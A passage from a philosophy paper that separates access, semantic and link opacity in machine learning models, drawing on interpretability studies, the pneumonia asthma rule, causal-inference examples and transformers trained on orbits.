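A model with three variables leaves little to find out, but in a larger system a person may have a complete record of everything that happens and still lack access in Facchini and Termine's sense. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, a processor that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's video game system. Engineers understand this chip at every level, from single transistors to the unit that does arithmetic. An earlier project had photographed the chip and worked out the connections among its 3,510 transistors, so researchers can use a simulator to follow the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording had the simulated chip start three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders*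 and *Pitfall*, and applied standard neuroscience methods to see whether these methods would recover what engineers already know.

In one analysis, Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, but Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to call one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors carry out simple functions such as addition and are not specific to any game. In another analysis, they looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. The activity of a few was strongly related to it, but the five that they present have no direct connection with the pixel's brightness. Analysing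 all the transistors together worked somewhat better, and picked out patterns that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory, but none of the methods produced the account of the chip that electrical engineering students learn.

This study is better read as evidence that availability is not sufficient for access than as a case of access without meaning. Access to a transistor includes knowing its functional role, and several of the analyses suggested the wrong role. An analyst who relied on those analyses could inspect every element and still lack access to many of them. The study's scope is also limited, since it tested particular methods on three games that were only starting up. The chip's engineers understand it, which proves that people can do so by other means.

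### One small network and 45,000 interpretations

Neural networks raise a further difficulty, because nobody designed their parts to carry out particular steps. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover a simple algorithm from a network's parameters and find where in the network it is carried out. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's own criteria single out one such explanation. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output, with 18 weights between units. It is small enough for researchers to list all its circuits, which are the parts of the network that contain at least one path from the inputs to the output.

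There is more than one way to compute XOR. A network could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it could check, for each input, whether it is true while the other is false. To find out which steps the network takes, Méloux and colleagues ran every circuit on its own and kept the 85 that computed XOR without error. They then tried to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. An interpretation was valid if the units' activations always matched the gates' outputs. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

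They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for groups of units that corresponded to the algorithms' intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed the value of a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and compared the outputs. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, and there were 159 ways of fitting them to it.

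When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one interpretation of its circuits. Training one network on several logical functions at once lowered the number of explanations, but only up to four functions.

Semantic opacity includes the case in which a model lacks a clear, well-defined interpretation. The XOR network has thousands of interpretations that pass the field's tests and are mostly incompatible with each other, so at least by those tests, it has no well-defined interpretation as a set of logic gates. A researcher can trace all the network's arithmetic, but she can't say where the OR step takes place, so she also lacks access at the level of logic gates. The experiment is therefore not an example of semantic opacity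 with full access.

Whether this matters depends on her purpose. Méloux and colleagues consider the view that an explanation only has to predict what a network does and allow people to control it. Any explanation that does both is enough if she wants nothing more, but she has no good grounds for choosing among them if she wants to know how the network actually reasons. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks differ drastically from large language models, but they think anyone who claims that the problem disappears in larger models has to show why.

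### What researchers can read in language models

Researchers who have all of a language model's parameters can find circuits for narrow tasks. One standard task is completing "When Ann and Tom went to the bank, Tom gave the form to" with "Ann". They have also traced how models recall certain facts. According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), an essay by the company Goodfire argues that many individual neurons are already interpretable. But *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that existing methods give only partial explanations, and only of processes simpler than the models' high-level cognitive abilities.

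Even for narrow tasks, the result depends on how finely researchers divide the model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits made of large components with circuits made of single neurons. The component circuits were consistent, but those for unrelated tasks overlapped heavily, so finding one reveals little about how the model solves a particular task. The neuron circuits were specific to their tasks but inconsistent, so they were too fine-grained to characterise a task in general.

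Several studies suggest that researchers will rarely find a single correct circuit. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), thirty small networks learned to track, without error, whether a sequence had so far contained an odd or an even number of ones. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer. They replaced the activations of a set of units with those from a different sequence and checked how often the output changed to match. The smallest set that worked more than 90 per cent of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The networks all behaved identically, so their behaviour did not determine the size of the circuit.

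*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that a single language model should contain several circuits that overlap little but produce almost the same output, because the number of possible circuits grows so quickly with the model's size. A small difference in output does not change the model's answer if that answer leads by a clear margin. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits with different structures that computed identical functions in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested three families of language models and found that alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

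If different circuits compute the same function, researchers may have identified the right algorithm and be uncertain only about its location. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices that researchers must make when looking for circuits, and the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers are then also uncertain about what the circuit does. A researcher with every parameter of a language model may thus lack both access and meaning at the level that interests her, so the small coded model remains the better example of access without meaning.

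### Reasoning text that is hidden or illegible

A system's contents can be access-opaque even when their meaning is clear. Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a provider can withhold this text. Suppose a bank sends loan applications to such a model. The model writes, in ordinary English, that an applicant has changed jobs three times in a year, that his income is therefore uncertain, and that the bank should refuse the loan. The provider passes on only the recommendation. Leaving aside what the law may require the bank to explain, the applicant cannot find out which steps the text contains or which of them led to the refusal. The text is access-opaque to him, although he would understand it easily if he saw it.

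Suppose another provider publishes the reasoning in full, but the text switches between languages mid-sentence, uses abbreviations that occur nowhere else and leaves out most connecting words. Researchers can see every character. They can also delete a passage, let the model continue from what remains and check whether the answer changes. They might learn which passages matter and what effect each one has, yet still be unable to say what any of them means. This would be another case of semantic opacity without access opacity.

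With two further cases, these examples cover all four combinations of the two forms:

| | Text in plain language | Illegible text |
|---|---|---|
| Provider publishes the text | Neither form | Semantic opacity only |
| Provider withholds the text | Access opacity only | Both forms |

The table covers only the reasoning text. The parameters of the model that generated it may be opaque to the applicant and the researchers in all four cases.

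### Grasping the meaning of something one cannot see

One could object that the table's entry for withheld plain text is impossible. The applicant has never seen the text, so he doesn't know what it means. If people can't interpret something they have never seen, access opacity always brings semantic opacity with it.

The entry is correct if it means that the text has a clear meaning, but wrong if it means that the applicant grasps that meaning. A text has a clear meaning for a person if someone with the same abilities and background knowledge could interpret it once given access. Whether a text is clear still depends on the stakeholder, so an English text has no clear meaning for someone who reads only Greek. Facchini and Termine suggest the first reading when they attribute semantic opacity to the format of the information. Locking a file does not change the format of the text inside or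 make it harder to interpret, so on this reading the objection fails and access and semantic opacity are easily shown to be independent.

But this reading fits badly with Facchini and Termine's claim that limited access to a model may cause semantic opacity by compromising people's ability to interpret the model. If semantic opacity depended only on the text and the reader's general abilities, withholding the text could not cause it. The causal claim makes more sense if semantic opacity means that a person does not actually grasp the meaning. Defending both claims therefore requires a case in which a person grasps what a system means without having access to it.

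The bank tellers that Zednik describes have access to the loan assessor's inputs and output, which they understand, but not to its hidden layers, which they do not understand. So they do not have meaning without access at either level, though they seem to because they know what goes in and what comes out without needing to know anything about the calculation in between.

In a better case, an engineer has to plan a repair to the bank's neural network but is not yet allowed to inspect it. A colleague who has studied the network tells her that it treats frequent job changes as a sign of uncertain income, and uncertain income as a reason to raise the risk estimate. She now understands something the network has learned and how the network uses it. But she does not know which units store this information or which weights she would have to change. Access includes knowing an element's location, which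 she needs for the repair, so the network is access-opaque to her even though she understands what the relevant part means.

The example would not work if the rejected applicant replaced the engineer. He has no use for the locations, so once someone has told him what the reasoning was and that it led to the refusal, he has all the access he needs. For some purposes, then, a person can't grasp a system's reasoning without gaining access to it. But the engineer is still a counterexample to the objection that access opacity always brings semantic opacity with it. Even if access can come at second hand, hers is limited because her colleague did not tell her the locations.

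### If meaning is a functional role

Another objection is that no one can have full access to a model without knowing what its elements mean. According to functional-role theories of meaning, a symbol's meaning comes from its role in inference and behaviour. The word "and", for example, means what it does because people infer "A and B" from A together with B, and infer A from "A and B". Facchini and Termine hold that access to an element includes knowing its functional role. If meaning is functional role, a person with full access to a model knows what everything in it means, so semantic opacity never occurs without access opacity.

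The coded model makes it hard to accept that an element's role is its whole meaning. The auditor knows that each one-unit increase in V2 lowers the score by 3. If that were all V2 meant, it would mean the same in a model of card fraud as in a model of rainfall with the same weights. V2's role could be defined more broadly to include its connections with the outside world, such as the payments from which the company calculates it. But Facchini and Termine mean the role an element plays in the structure and functioning of the system, and the auditor can know all about that role without knowing anything about payments. So if meaning depends partly on the world, as some theories hold, someone can have access to a model without knowing what its elements mean.

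Knowing every calculation in a network may not be enough to know what roles its parts play, even if only internal roles count and the auditor is wrong to expect any further meaning, as a defender of the objection could insist. The XOR network performs a single set of calculations, yet Méloux and colleagues found thousands of ways to assign logic gates to its units.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if the mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complicated. Without some limit on the mappings, saying that a network carries out a certain algorithm gives no information about the network. Most researchers allow only linear mappings, which treat each variable as a weighted sum of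 activations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a dispute about this limit. Small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences had clearly non-linear representations, but there was no known example of a non-linear representation that realises a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Until researchers agree on which mappings to allow, a person could know every weight without knowing the roles that supposedly give the network's parts their meaning.

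The objection succeeds if there is a correct limit on the mappings and access includes the high-level roles that this limit picks out. Someone with full access would then know all the roles, which on a purely internal theory of meaning are the meanings. She might not recognise them as meanings, just as a person could learn every rule for moving an unfamiliar mark around in equations without noticing that it works as a minus sign. But this leaves only a small gap between access and meaning. Facchini and Termine avoid the problem by separating what a model means from how it functions. Their claim of independence therefore depends on rejecting purely internal theories of meaning, which they do not argue against.

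Zednik's argument makes this separation harder to maintain, and it doesn't rely on any theory of meaning. He argues that high-level representations may be far more relevant to explaining a network's behaviour than individual weights, and he allows that the relevant elements may even include reasons. Suppose an engineer wants to know the network's reason for turning an applicant down. If she has found a pattern in the hidden layer that raises the risk estimate but doesn't know that it stands for uncertain income, she doesn't know the reason, and the meaning she lacks is one of the elements that explain the behaviour. For someone looking for reasons, the two forms of opacity probably coincide. They remain distinct for the auditor because she has to explain how three numbers lead to a verdict. She needs the numbers' names to judge whether the company should use the model.

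### Parameters without a fixed meaning

The computer scientist Anders Søgaard accepts that the parameters of deep neural networks have no defined meaning, but denies that this makes the networks opaque. He tests a suspected source of opacity by adding it to a small, transparent model and considering whether the model becomes opaque. For the lack of defined meaning, he compares a hidden unit with a compound quantity such as mass, which is the product of volume and density. Adding a question about mass to a small decision tree does not make the tree hard to understand. People also usually regard some clustering methods as transparent, even though their groups do not correspond directly to anything in the real world.

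A hidden unit may combine so many inputs that nobody can say what it stands for. Søgaard attributes this difficulty to the number of inputs, and therefore to size. He examines five properties of deep neural networks and finds that only size is sufficient to make their inferences opaque. He admits that he has no proof that size is the only source of this opacity, but he has found no small model with opaque inferences.

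Whether Søgaard disagrees with Facchini and Termine depends on what he means by "opaque". He defines a network's inferences as opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it predicts a certain output from a certain input. The auditor can say that a high V1 and a low V2 raise the coded model's score, and that a score above 4 leads to "yes". If that is enough, the model is transparent in Søgaard's sense even though she cannot say what it is about, and his notion is close to access opacity. His argument then supports the claim of independence, because it shows that a model can lack meaning without being hard to trace. If experts must also say what the variables stand for, the coded model is a small model with opaque inferences, and his hypothesis that no such models exist is false.

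Søgaard could answer that he is concerned with hidden parameters, whereas in the coded model the inputs lack meaning. If the inputs of a small network have names, each hidden unit can be described as a mixture of named quantities, much like mass. This is a good reason not to call the parameters of every neural network meaningless. But people may know exactly what a unit combines and still disagree about what it contributes to the network's reasoning. The XOR network is tiny, and its inputs stand for true and false, yet its circuits have thousands of interpretations. The number of interpretations grows quickly with network size.

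## Link opacity compared with the other two

Access and semantic opacity concern the system itself, whereas link opacity concerns what people can learn from the system about the world. To show that link opacity is distinct from the other two, we need two examples. In one, someone can trace and interpret a system but cannot use it to explain its target phenomenon. In the other, someone can use a system to explain its target phenomenon but cannot trace or interpret the system.

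### Understanding from opaque networks

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main limit on scientists' understanding of a phenomenon is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model with the phenomenon, rather than ignorance of how the model works.

Her simplest case is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which he used to test whether individual preferences alone could segregate neighbourhoods. He placed two types of coin on a checkerboard and moved a coin to the nearest empty square whenever more than 70 per cent of its neighbours were of the other type. The board ended up segregated. This is a how-possibly explanation, because it identifies a mechanism that could produce segregation. To explain why actual cities are segregated, researchers also needed evidence that people move for this reason. They found some limited evidence only many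 years later, although the model's workings had been clear from the start. Conversely, someone can use the model to understand segregation without knowing which programming language a computer version is written in.

Sullivan then compares three deep neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or healthy. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy.

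Another network, deep patient, predicts diseases such as schizophrenia from medical records, but it had unexpected trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected this was because doctors often screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test is weak evidence about a patient's health. Sullivan infers that the network partly relies on doctors' earlier decisions to order tests. Researchers can use the network to form hypotheses about why people fall ill, but other research has to confirm them.

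The remaining network estimates from dating-site photographs whether a person is gay. Given five photographs each of a gay person and a straight person, it correctly identified which was gay 91 per cent of the time for men and 83 per cent for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormone exposure before birth affects sexual orientation. But many of the features it used were cultural, such as grooming and the conventions of dating photographs. Sullivan concludes that the network provides no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from. She argues that since the three networks are equally opaque but provide different amounts of understanding, something other than opacity must account for the difference. Elsewhere she calls opacity largely an external problem, that of connecting the model with its target.

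### Does opacity still limit understanding?

Philosophers who disagree with Sullivan reply that her comparison of the three networks shows that evidence for the link matters, but doesn't support her other conclusion, that opacity is harmless. Testing whether opacity is harmless would require networks that differ in opacity but have equally good evidence for the link.

The critics also reject Sullivan's analogy with a program that computes factorials, which a climate scientist can use without knowing its method. They reply that the scientist knows what a factorial is, whereas nobody has a comparably short description of the function that an image classifier computes. There are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible black-and-white images of just 28 by 28 pixels, and developers know the right answer for only a tiny sample of them.

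This matters because a network may predict well for the wrong reasons. Scientists who do not know which features it uses cannot tell whether its success depends on the causes of the phenomenon or on accidental correlations in the data. The critics accept that an opaque network can suggest hypotheses and add to people's knowledge of a subject, but they deny that it can explain why something happens while so little is known about why it predicts well. They also doubt that understanding a model and reducing link uncertainty are separate tasks. For example, the discovery that the dating-photograph network responds to grooming is about both the network and its connection with the world.

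Sullivan and her critics disagree less than they seem to. In *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, a reply to two other critics, Sullivan says that people must know a model's general task, and she accepts that knowing which features it relies on can help to establish the link. Her critics have a good case that ignorance of a network often limits what scientists can learn from it. But this does not make access opacity sufficient for link opacity. For that to be true, no access-opaque system could ever convey an explanation.

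### Link opacity and link uncertainty

Facchini and Termine say that link opacity resembles link uncertainty, and that it makes it harder for people to establish whether a model represents its target as it actually is or only as it might be. But they define link opacity in terms of the information a system conveys, while Sullivan defines link uncertainty in terms of the evidence that supports a model, so one can occur without the other.

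The melanoma network has little link uncertainty, because independent research connects the appearance of moles with cancer. It is still link-opaque to a biologist who wants to know what makes skin cells malignant, because she would learn almost nothing about that from it. Schelling's model had the opposite problem when he introduced it. He specified the mechanism fully but had no evidence that it operated in real cities. Whether the model was also link-opaque depends on what "convey" means. If a model conveys a mechanism by specifying the right one, Schelling's may have done so before anyone could confirm it. If people also need grounds for believing that the mechanism is right, a sufficiently uncertain link always makes a model link-opaque.

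In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2025) argues that Sullivan has misidentified what is missing. In Jensen's view, machine-learning models are empirically grounded because they discover real dependencies in data, but people don't know which causal mechanisms produce those dependencies. Jensen calls this "mechanism uncertainty" and compares the models to phenomenological models in science, which describe how a phenomenon behaves without explaining it. Mechanism uncertainty is close to what Facchini and Termine call opacity of mechanisms, and it fits the melanoma network better than link uncertainty does.

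### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One of the project's systems learned readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

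The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than patients in general. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home could therefore have sent home people who badly needed to stay.

The project's neural networks were more accurate than its rules, but the researchers assumed the networks had learned the same dangerous pattern, and they could not tell what others the networks had learned. They instead chose logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability.

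Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a more accurate model that people can still read:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the probability that the patient dies, each x is a feature such as age or heart rate, and g converts the probability to a scale on which contributions add up. Each fⱼ is a graph that shows how one feature affects the predicted risk, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of features. The data covered 14,199 patients. The model used all 46 features and ten pairs, and its ROC-AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression.

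This model also lowers the predicted risk for asthma. A doctor can find the asthma graph, see what it contributes to any patient's score, and delete or redraw it. She also knows what the graph is about, so the model is neither access-opaque nor semantically opaque to her. But she can't learn from it why asthmatic patients die less often. None of the 46 features records how intensively the hospital treated a patient, so the model cannot show that treatment is responsible. The model is link-opaque to her if she wants to use it to understand how asthma affects pneumonia.

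Link opacity concerns what people can learn from the system. The model was therefore link-opaque to the researchers even though they knew about intensive care from other sources, because they had to use that knowledge to correct it. The model also associates chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk. Caruana and colleagues could read both graphs but did not know the reason, and they only suspect that such patients receive earlier or more aggressive care.

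Sullivan says that the project's neural network found a real empirical link but did not represent the target of interest. Whether this is a defect depends on the user's purpose. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the readable model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. An insurer may only need to predict deaths under existing care, whereas a doctor needs to know what would happen if she changed that care. Deleting the asthma graph would make the model safer for the doctor, but it would not add the missing explanation, because the model would then predict risk as if asthma were irrelevant.

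### Why the same data can have different causes

In Pearl's hierarchy, the insurer is asking about association and the doctor about intervention, which is one level up. Information from one level may not be enough to answer a question at the next.

Let X = 1 mean that a patient sleeps badly and Y = 1 that the patient is anxious. Suppose that each is true of half of all patients and that X and Y agree 80 per cent of the time:

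| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 40% | 10% |
| X = 0 | 10% | 40% |

Among patients who sleep badly (X = 1), 40 out of every 50 are anxious (Y = 1), so P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.8. At least three causal structures would produce these figures. Bad sleep might cause anxiety, with Y taking the value of X 80 per cent of the time. Anxiety might cause bad sleep, with X taking the value of Y 80 per cent of the time. Or a stressful job might cause both, for example if X always matches whether the job is stressful and Y matches it 80 per cent of the time.

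Now suppose that researchers make every patient sleep badly, by waking them at night:

| Causal structure | Probability of anxiety if we observe X = 1 | Probability of anxiety if we set X to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 80% | 80% |
| Y causes X | 80% | 50% |
| A stressful job causes both | 80% | 50% |

If anxiety causes bad sleep, waking people up does not make them anxious, and Y stays at 50 per cent. The same is true if a stressful job causes both. Data from more patients would make the 80 per cent estimate more precise, but would not show which row is correct.

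An experiment would show whether bad sleep causes anxiety, but it might not answer counterfactual questions. Suppose that in one town, 80 per cent of people are anxious only when they sleep badly and the other 20 per cent only when they sleep well. In a second town, 60 per cent are anxious only when they sleep badly, 20 per cent are always anxious and 20 per cent never are. An experiment in either town would find that 80 per cent of people are anxious after bad sleep and 20 per cent after good sleep. But the towns differ in how likely it is that an anxious patient who slept badly would have been calm after a good night. In the first town, she certainly would have been. In the second, the chance is 60/(60 + 20), or 75 per cent, because she might be someone who is always anxious.

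A model can have link opacity without access opacity or semantic opacity. For example, a learned model of the original data could consist of only the first table, which anyone can calculate with and whose entries all have a clear meaning. The model would still be causally opaque to a doctor who wants to know whether a sleeping pill would relieve her patient's anxiety.

We can also turn the example into a Padoa pair. Suppose two clinics have the same data and the same model, which consists of the table and an arrow that means "bad sleep causes anxiety". In the first clinic the arrow is correct, and a trial has confirmed it. In the second, anxiety causes bad sleep. The doctors in both clinics can inspect every part of the model and know what it means, but only those in the first learn the real cause from it. The clinics are alike in access and semantic opacity but differ in link opacity, so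 no definition of link opacity in terms of the other two can be right about both.

### Predicting orbits without learning the force

An accurate and readable model can leave out laws, just as it can leave out causes. Johannes Kepler discovered that each planet moves around the sun in an ellipse. His model predicts orbits almost perfectly, and people can trace and interpret all of it, but it does not explain why planets move this way. Isaac Newton explained this with laws of motion and a force of gravity, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

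Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network that predicts orbits would also learn Newtonian mechanics. They used Newton's laws to simulate planets moving around a sun, with orbits shaped like those of known planets outside our solar system, and ignored the planets' small pull on each other. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the planets' next positions from sequences of their earlier coordinates. It predicted accurately even for solar systems outside its training data.

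Vafa and colleagues then trained this network further on a small set of examples whose correct output was the force on a planet. If the network had already learned Newtonian mechanics, a few examples should have been enough for it to predict the force elsewhere, but its predictions were poor. To find out what law the predictions implied, the researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The resulting formulas did not resemble Newton's law, and they changed depending on which part of the data the researchers used.

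The force test was one application of a more general method, the inductive bias probe. A network's inductive bias is the set of patterns it tends to adopt when generalising from little data. To measure it, Vafa and colleagues repeatedly train a network on small artificial tasks whose answers depend only on the true state of the system. For orbits, that state is the bodies' relative positions, relative velocities and masses.

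When there are finitely many states and only two possible answers, the probe gives two scores. One is the probability that the network gives the same answer for two inputs that share a state. The other is the probability that it gives different answers for two inputs with different states. Both are needed because a network that always gives the same answer gets a perfect score on the first and zero on the second. For orbits, where states vary continuously, the researchers compared the network with an idealised learner that receives the true state. The network showed little bias towards Newtonian mechanics. Networks trained on the board game Othello had a similar weakness and tended to group positions by which moves were legal instead of by where the pieces were.

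The orbit network has link opacity, but its parameters are also hard to interpret, so Kepler's ellipses remain the better example of link opacity without the other two. The network does show that a system can predict a phenomenon well without behaving as if it had learned the law that governs it.

The test also measures behaviour. Vafa and colleagues chose not to look for the state inside the network, partly because researchers may be able to read several different states off the same network without knowing which one it uses. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) states their result more strongly, saying that gravitational forces failed to emerge in the network's internal representations. But a network could represent a force and still fail to use it on a new task. *From Kepler to Newton* also reports that the failure occurred even when a transformer as large as GPT-2, an early language model,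 was trained on 20 billion tokens (small units of data). It treats the cause as an open question and looks for it in the network's inductive biases. The result is therefore evidence about one way of training transformers, and other ways might succeed.

### Explanations from a closed system

Suppose a company trains a different system on orbits, keeps its workings secret and only lets outsiders ask it questions. A physicist asks what governs the planets' motion, and the system prints Newton's law of gravitation with a short explanation in English. She tests the law on comets, moons and falling objects, and it holds. She also wants to know how the system found the law, so she can judge when the system is likely to make mistakes, but the company won't let her look. The system is access-opaque to her, but she has learned the law from it. If this is possible, access opacity is not sufficient for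 link opacity.

Link opacity is defined by what a system conveys, and systems convey things through their outputs. The system therefore conveys an explanation of the orbits by printing the law, even if only the law seems to explain them. Sullivan similarly holds that a model need not itself be an explanation to lead people to one, and that this explanation gives them understanding once external evidence connects the model with the phenomenon.

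Testing the law matters because a system could print a false law just as fluently. The tests don't require access to the system, since anyone can observe comets and falling objects. A physicist who could only inspect the system might be worse off than one who could only test the law.

Complete semantic opacity is sufficient for link opacity, because a system that is entirely meaningless to someone cannot explain anything to her. If the system had printed the law in a code that the physicist could not read, she would have learned nothing. But semantic opacity can also be partial. Suppose the company lets the physicist inspect the system after all, and she finds millions of numbers from which she cannot reconstruct any reasoning that leads to the law. Facchini and Termine call this inferential opacity. She can still read the law and test it, so semantic opacity can occur without link opacity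 if it affects only what happens inside the system and not its output.

### Trusting a system and learning from it

Doboszewski and Elder discuss real scientific uses of opaque systems, but their argument is mainly about reliability. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to produce images of black holes. Its data are sparse and noisy, so many different images fit them, and astronomers collect data faster than they can analyse them. The 2019 image of the black hole M87*, for example, used observations from 2017. Machine learning could speed up the analysis.

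Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can rely on an opaque method without making it transparent if they meet certain conditions. They must train it on sufficiently diverse data and keep track of the biases their choices introduce. They should also test it in a domain they have already explored by other means. If they apply it in a new domain, its results have to agree with those of independent methods.

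One example of an opaque method that works is a search for asteroids in images from the Hubble Space Telescope. More than 11,000 volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails in the images, and researchers used these to train a classifier, which found 2,487 new trails. Scientists confirmed 1,701 of them without knowing how the classifier recognised a trail. But a list of trails does not explain why asteroids move as they do, and nobody expected the classifier to explain it. The search is evidence that people can trust a system they cannot trace, but not that such a system can convey causes or laws.

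Doboszewski and Elder think that opaque methods can contribute to understanding. They cite the philosopher Helen Meskhidze, who argues that machine learning gives cosmologists understanding when they combine it with simulations of how matter in the universe clumps together. The simulations already contain the relevant physics, so the understanding comes partly from models that are not opaque. Her example therefore supports the physicist's case less than a closed system that supplied the physics itself would.

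A model that contains the right kind of physics may still be unreliable and hard to trace. Astronomers simulate the hot gas around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, using general relativity and the physics of magnetised fluids. They put these laws into the simulations and know what the quantities stand for. Yet none of the simulations met all eleven constraints derived from observations. Six seemed to meet them all at first, but each failed at least one when the researchers ran it for longer. The researchers cannot tell whether the physics is incomplete, a measurement is wrong or the calculation is inaccurate. The simulations are therefore access-opaque even though their contents have a clear meaning, and they do not yet explain what astronomers observe.

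### Can machine learning get beyond association?

Facchini and Termine held in 2022 that machine-learning systems lacked imagination and usually stayed at the level of association. If this were true of all machine learning, every learning system would be link-opaque to anyone who asked it a causal question, and machine learning could not produce the closed system that discovers Newton's law.

The example of sleep and anxiety supports part of their claim. A system that receives only the table and makes no assumptions about causes cannot work out whether a sleeping pill would help, but neither could a human statistician. People get further by running experiments, making assumptions and learning from others who have done so, and learning systems can do the same. A language model, for instance, learns from text in which scientists propose hidden causes and report experiments. It can propose such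 causes too, whether or not this counts as imagination, and people can test them.

In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved a theorem that goes further for agents, which are systems that choose actions to reach goals. Any agent that reliably achieves a wide enough range of goals, including ones that take many steps, must have learned a model of its environment. This model gives the probability that a given action in a given situation will lead to each possible next situation.

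The proof recovers these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose that pressing a lever releases food 70 per cent of the time. We let the agent choose whether its goal for the next 100 presses is to get food at most k times or more than k times. If k is 90, a competent agent chooses "at most", and if k is 50, it chooses "more than". It switches when k is near 70, which reveals the probability it is acting on. The estimate becomes more accurate as the goals get longer and the agent fails less often.

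These probabilities describe what happens when the agent acts, so they belong to the level of intervention. They can be recovered without looking inside the agent, so someone who can give it goals and watch what it does could learn them even if the system is closed. This supports separating access opacity from link opacity better than the imaginary orbit system does, because it does not depend on the system printing an explanation.

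But the theorem assumes that the agent can fully observe an environment with finitely many states, and it does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead or to systems that only predict. It is therefore consistent with Vafa and colleagues' finding that their orbit network did not learn Newton's law. And since experiments do not always settle counterfactual questions, a model that predicts the effects of actions may not settle them either. Facchini and Termine's claim is therefore roughly right about models fitted to passive observations without causal assumptions, but too strong as a claim about machine learning in general.

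### If meaning depends on the world

Some theories of meaning give another reason to doubt that semantic and link opacity are independent. According to these theories, a state means what it tracks in the world, much as the number of rings in a tree trunk indicates the tree's age. (Functional-role theories, by contrast, may explain meaning only by what happens inside the system.) If a neural network's states get their meaning by tracking things, nobody can say what they mean without knowing how they are connected with the world, so a link-opaque system would always be semantically opaque too.

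This argument confuses two connections. One is between a state of the model and the thing it tracks. The other, which link opacity is about, is between a phenomenon and its causes. The asthma variable in the pneumonia model tracks whether a patient has asthma, and doctors know that it does, so they know what it means even on this theory. They still can't learn from the model why asthmatic patients die less often. Even if tracking is itself causal, because asthma leads a doctor to record it and the record determines the variable, the causes of an entry in a medical record are different from the causes of a death from pneumonia.

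The argument is stronger when a state stands for something theoretical. Suppose a researcher claims that a pattern in the orbit network represents gravitational force. If all her examples involve bodies with the same masses, the force depends only on the distance, and a pattern that tracks one also tracks the other. She has to vary the masses to tell them apart, and she has to know some physics to realise this. She therefore needs knowledge of the phenomenon to interpret the pattern. But she already had this knowledge and did not get it from the network, which may still be link-opaque to her.

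People can also grasp a meaning without knowing everything that determines it. They used the word "water" long before anyone knew that water is H₂O, although the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that what the word refers to had always depended on this chemical structure. A doctor who reads "asthma" on a graph likewise understands the word without knowing what asthma does to the lungs.

Sometimes one missing fact causes both semantic and link opacity. If researchers don't know whether a state in the dating-photograph network tracks the shape of a man's jaw or how he trims his beard, they can't say what the state means or whether the network's success has anything to do with hormones before birth. If they then discover that it tracks beards, they know what the state means but still have no explanation of sexual orientation.

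## All eight combinations, and whether one property lies underneath

To show that all three forms of opacity can vary freely, we need eight cases, one for each combination, because separating the forms two at a time doesn't establish this. One small invented example can supply all eight.

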